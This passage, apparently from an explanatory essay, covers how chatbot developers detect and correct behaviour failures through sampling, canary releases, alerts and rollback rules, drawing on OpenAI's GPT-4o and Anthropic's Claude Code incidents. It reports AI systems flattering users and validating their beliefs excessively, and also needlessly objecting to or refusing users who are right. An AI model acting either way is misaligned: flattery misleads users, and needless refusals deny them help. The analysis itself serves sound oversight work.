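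The funnel experiment shows the danger of adjusting a process that was already on target. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that such situations are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. A chatbot's behavior can really change whenever its developer releases a new version, and the change lasts until someone corrects it. The experiment is therefore a reason to check a second sample before correcting, but it doesn't justify leaving a confirmed problem alone.

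Checking takes time, as Anthropic found when users complained about Claude Code in March 2026. At first, the company had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. The reduced reasoning setting that caused some of the problems stayed in place for 34 days.

### What complaints leave out

A developer who waits for new reports still depends on who sends them, and few users rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), one of the few sources to publish a figure for this, describes a workplace coding chatbot whose 372 sampled users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns over nine weeks.

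People who give feedback are more often dissatisfied than those who don't. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings alone suggested a quality of 34 percent, while their method estimated 83 percent. Because the second figure is an estimate, the ratings may not have been off by that much. But in simulations where they knew the true quality, the average rating was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method came within 4 to 13 points, provided that the developer knew roughly how often people gave a thumbs-up and how much more often they gave a thumbs-down.

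Users mostly complain about whatever is wrong now. When a chatbot flatters people, some complain about the flattery, but hardly anyone reports when it disagrees about the right amount. Once a correction makes it argumentative, the complaints about flattery stop and different users start to complain. Developers can use complaints to tell which direction to correct in, but not how far to go. A developer who keeps correcting until the complaints about flattery stop may not discover the opposite failure until the correction has already gone too far.

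People also complain less about flattery than about the opposite failure, because many enjoy being flattered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to identify rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by validating users excessively.

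A hypothetical chatbot flatters users excessively in 20,000 of a million conversations and objects needlessly in 5,000. One in 1,000 flattered users complains, compared with one in 50 users who get a needless objection, so the developer receives 20 complaints about flattery and 100 about objections. The developer concludes that the chatbot should be more agreeable, even though excessive flattery is four times as common as needless objections.

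A random sample of all conversations avoids this problem. The same study classified 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not anyone had rated them. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent, or about one in 1,300. According to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic later used a classifier on conversations where people had asked for personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9 percent overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

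These samples include people who never complain, but Anthropic's classifier checked for only one of the two failures. It measured willingness to push back and to maintain positions when challenged, so a model that argued with everyone might score very well. A second classifier would have to find cases where the user was right and Claude disagreed anyway, which is harder to judge, especially in a conversation about someone's marriage.

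Complaints can still be a useful reason to investigate. In August 2026, a TechRadar writer noticed ChatGPT swearing before he had sworn himself, though he had said "God damn". TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reports that colleagues and two Reddit threads described the same thing. A developer can check a claim like that within hours by counting swear words in conversations where the user didn't swear. The site's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* compared users' claims that ChatGPT was as flattering as ever with five tests by a reporter, and the results didn't match the claims. Neither the claims nor five tests can settle the question, but OpenAI could run 5,000 tests.

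### Releasing in stages

When several changes overlap, it is hard to know which one to undo. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code reached different users on different dates, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Making one change at a time avoids this problem but is slow. Ten changes at two weeks each would take almost five months. A faster way is to give different changes to separate random groups of users, then test the combination before releasing it to everyone. Changes that look good separately may not look good together, as with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

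Prompt edits need the same care even when they seem harmless. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports the effects of adding general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small models. The rules cut Qwen 2.5's score from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a test of answering from supplied documents with proper citations. Stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction in both models. A developer can find such conflicts before users do by removing each line of the prompt in turn and rerunning all the tests.

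A *canary* release then gives the new version to a small share of users, while everyone else keeps the old one. The plan below is an invented example.

| Stage | Share of users | Minimum time | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | None outside the company | 1 week | Obvious faults in the exact version the public will get |
| Canary | 5% | 2 days | Sharp changes in refusals, objections or answer length |
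| Partial release | 50% | 2 weeks | Both error rates, from random samples of conversations |
| Full release | 100% | 4 weeks before the next correction | Slow effects, such as growing reliance on the chatbot |

Commey suggests running a canary on 5 to 10 percent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. That is enough data for a large chatbot, but a small company needs a longer trial. If a company has 2,000 conversations a day, the canary would include at most 400. Even if none of them contained a needless objection, the true rate could still be about 0.75 percent, nearly twice the break-even rate in the opening section's example.

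#### Alarms for both errors

Someone also has to monitor for failures in both directions during the trial. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring unusual patterns of refusal as well as leaks and misuse. A developer correcting sycophancy would similarly set one alert for when the model gives in to mistaken users and another for when it disagrees with users who are right.

A program can count refusals immediately, but someone has to review a sample to find out how many were justified. Developers can therefore pause a release the same day the refusal count suddenly jumps, then use the reviewed sample to decide whether to resume it.

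Totals can also hide changes that cancel out. *RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions on the same requests and measuring how often the type of outcome differs:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right],$$

where $g(x)$ is the outcome for request $x$, such as an answer or a refusal. Suppose each version refuses 50 of 1,000 requests, but the new one answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The refusal rate stays at 5 percent, while $D$ is 6 percent. Those 60 requests are the ones to inspect, since some of the changes may be improvements. The measure misses an answer that becomes more flattering or less accurate, because it is still an answer.

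#### A rollback rule fixed beforehand

A *rollback* restores the previous model or prompt. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for a canary release to have an explicit stopping condition and a person with the authority to stop it. Without a stopping condition, a team that has worked on a correction for months can always find a reason to extend the trial. The new version must also stay the same throughout the trial, or the developer will release something it hasn't tested.

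The rule for deciding when to correct again has to allow for chance. If a developer checks for a change every day for two weeks, and each check has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51 percent. Requiring a difference of three standard errors reduces that to about 4 percent.

The rollback rule should also compare the new version with the old one, because a rollback brings back the failure that prompted the correction. If the new version rejects 9 percent of correct claims, just over a limit of 8 percent, but gives in to far fewer mistaken users than the old one, a weaker version of the correction may be better than a full rollback. In the meantime, the developer can hold the release at its current stage.

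Evidence from other kinds of machine learning suggests that staged releases aren't always worth the delay. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a cautious system on 13 streams of data whose patterns changed over time. The system retrained a prediction model only when it had enough evidence, raised an alert when it didn't, and put every retrained model through a two-stage canary release. When the penalty for retraining was no more than that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher penalties, there were four streams on which the cautious system beat both simpler retraining policies and doing nothing, each within a limited range of penalties.

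These were not chatbots, and the scoring treated every wrong prediction as equally bad, so it gave the canary no extra credit for preventing a rare disaster. But with chatbots too, most users still have the old failure while a good correction is limited to a canary. If a change, such as using fewer emojis, is easy to undo and unlikely to hurt anyone, a developer can reasonably skip the long wait.

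Companies that build on someone else's model may not control the release. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that providers can update hosted models without changing the version name. They propose that each company write down how the model must behave in its product, test each update against those requirements, and block any that fails. Blocking works only if the provider keeps the old version available. Otherwise the company can do little except change its prompt or switch providers.

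### When speed should win

Severe harm justifies acting before the evidence is complete. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day encourages self-harm in one of every 100,000, or 1,000 a day. A hurried prompt instruction would prevent 800 of these cases a day but cause 500,000 needless objections. The instruction is worth adding because encouraging self-harm is surely more than 625 times as bad as objecting needlessly. Waiting two weeks for a more precise correction would allow 11,200 cases that the instruction would have prevented.

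Rolling back to the previous version is often safer than adding a new instruction to the prompt, because the developer already knows how the previous version behaves with millions of users. A new instruction, however, can take effect while a rollback is still under way. Switching off one feature can also work. Google did this when it stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

OpenAI combined the two in April 2025. It edited the prompt as a stopgap, then restored the old model slowly enough to avoid causing new problems. An emergency instruction should also have an end date. If it stays in place after the developer retrains or replaces the model, the developer has corrected the same failure twice, as in the second round of the delay model.

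Rolling back a correction can't undo actions the software may already have taken on a user's behalf, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The more irreversible actions a system can take, the stronger the case for releasing a correction slowly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch. Previously, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI said it would now block launches based on imperfect measurements or experts' impressions, even if trials with users looked good. This responds directly to its mistake in April, when it released the update despite some testers' unease.

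OpenAI also planned to include sycophancy tests in its release process, improve its trials with users, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch. Volunteers may notice things that tests miss, but they probably differ from people who don't sign up to try new chatbots. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with users who eventually tire of flattery, but less with those who never do.

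Later that year, OpenAI set out a five-step process for responses to people in mental distress. Georgetown Law (2025) lists the steps as defining the problem, measuring it, validating the approach, reducing the risk, and continuing to measure and adjust. None of the steps specifically requires measuring the opposite failure, such as talking to an ordinary user as if they were in crisis.

Anthropic made more technical changes after the Claude Code problems. It said it would run broad tests on each model separately for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep removing lines one at a time to measure their effects. It built tools that make prompt edits easier to review, and told its developers to apply changes meant for one model to that model alone. It also said more of its staff would use the public version, and that any change that might make the model less capable would go through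 a waiting period (a "soak period") and a gradual release.

Under that last condition, a line that makes Claude Code less flattering or more cautious could be released without the waiting period because it might not seem to threaten capability, even though it could still cause an opposite failure.

### Whether the new rules work

The best evidence would be a list of releases the new rules stopped, but companies seldom disclose these. Neither company appears to have published a test of its new process, so the remaining evidence is the record of later incidents.

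OpenAI's record is encouraging in some ways. It withdrew the o4-mini update because of a side effect, checked the warmer GPT-5 for sycophancy, and disclosed GPT-5.3 Instant's weaker safety results itself. But it still released GPT-5.3 Instant, so better measurement alone didn't prevent a questionable trade-off.

OpenAI withdrew one of its five major GPT-4o updates because of flattery. It withdrew none of the ten changes of tone it made between August 2025 and August 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the new rules helped. If each of the ten had carried the same one-in-five risk, there would have been an 11 percent chance of OpenAI withdrawing none, and many of them were smaller than the earlier updates. OpenAI also published no measured result for five of the ten.

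Milder problems still got through, including GPT-5.2 Instant's lectures and GPT-5.3 Instant's teasing offers. In October 2026, the Hungarian news article *Egy korszak véget ér*, published by PCWPlus, described OpenAI as still working to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. This could mean that the earlier corrections did not fully work, or that each new model needs correcting again.

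The goblin habit is the most instructive case because an expert's impression did lead to a measurement. According to OpenAI, a safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's answers and asked colleagues to include the words in a check. They found the 175 percent increase in "goblin" but didn't consider it alarming. Leaving the model alone was defensible, since the words did little harm, but an increase that large was unlikely to be noise. Looking for the cause then would have taken little effort and might have kept the habit out of the data for GPT-5.5.

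Anthropic's new rules would probably have caught the length limit, one of the three original problems, because the company found it by removing prompt lines one at a time and running more tests. The rules might not have prevented the reduced reasoning setting, because Anthropic's tests had already shown a slight loss of intelligence and the company accepted it in exchange for faster answers. Anthropic reversed that decision because users preferred slower, better answers, and a gradual release could have revealed this preference sooner.

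The third problem, the bug that erased earlier reasoning, would have been the hardest to catch. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A gradual release would have helped only if someone had compared those sessions separately. Anthropic later ran its automated review on the faulty code with enough context, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not. Newer models may therefore prevent some of these errors.

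Users have also questioned whether Anthropic fully undid the length limit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user still found instructions about brevity in the prompt after April 20. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", don't match the line that Anthropic withdrew, so they may have come from other instructions. The user reported better results after adding reminders to counteract these instructions. One person's experience isn't enough to show that they are harmful, but Anthropic could check using its own method of removing each line and rerunning the tests.
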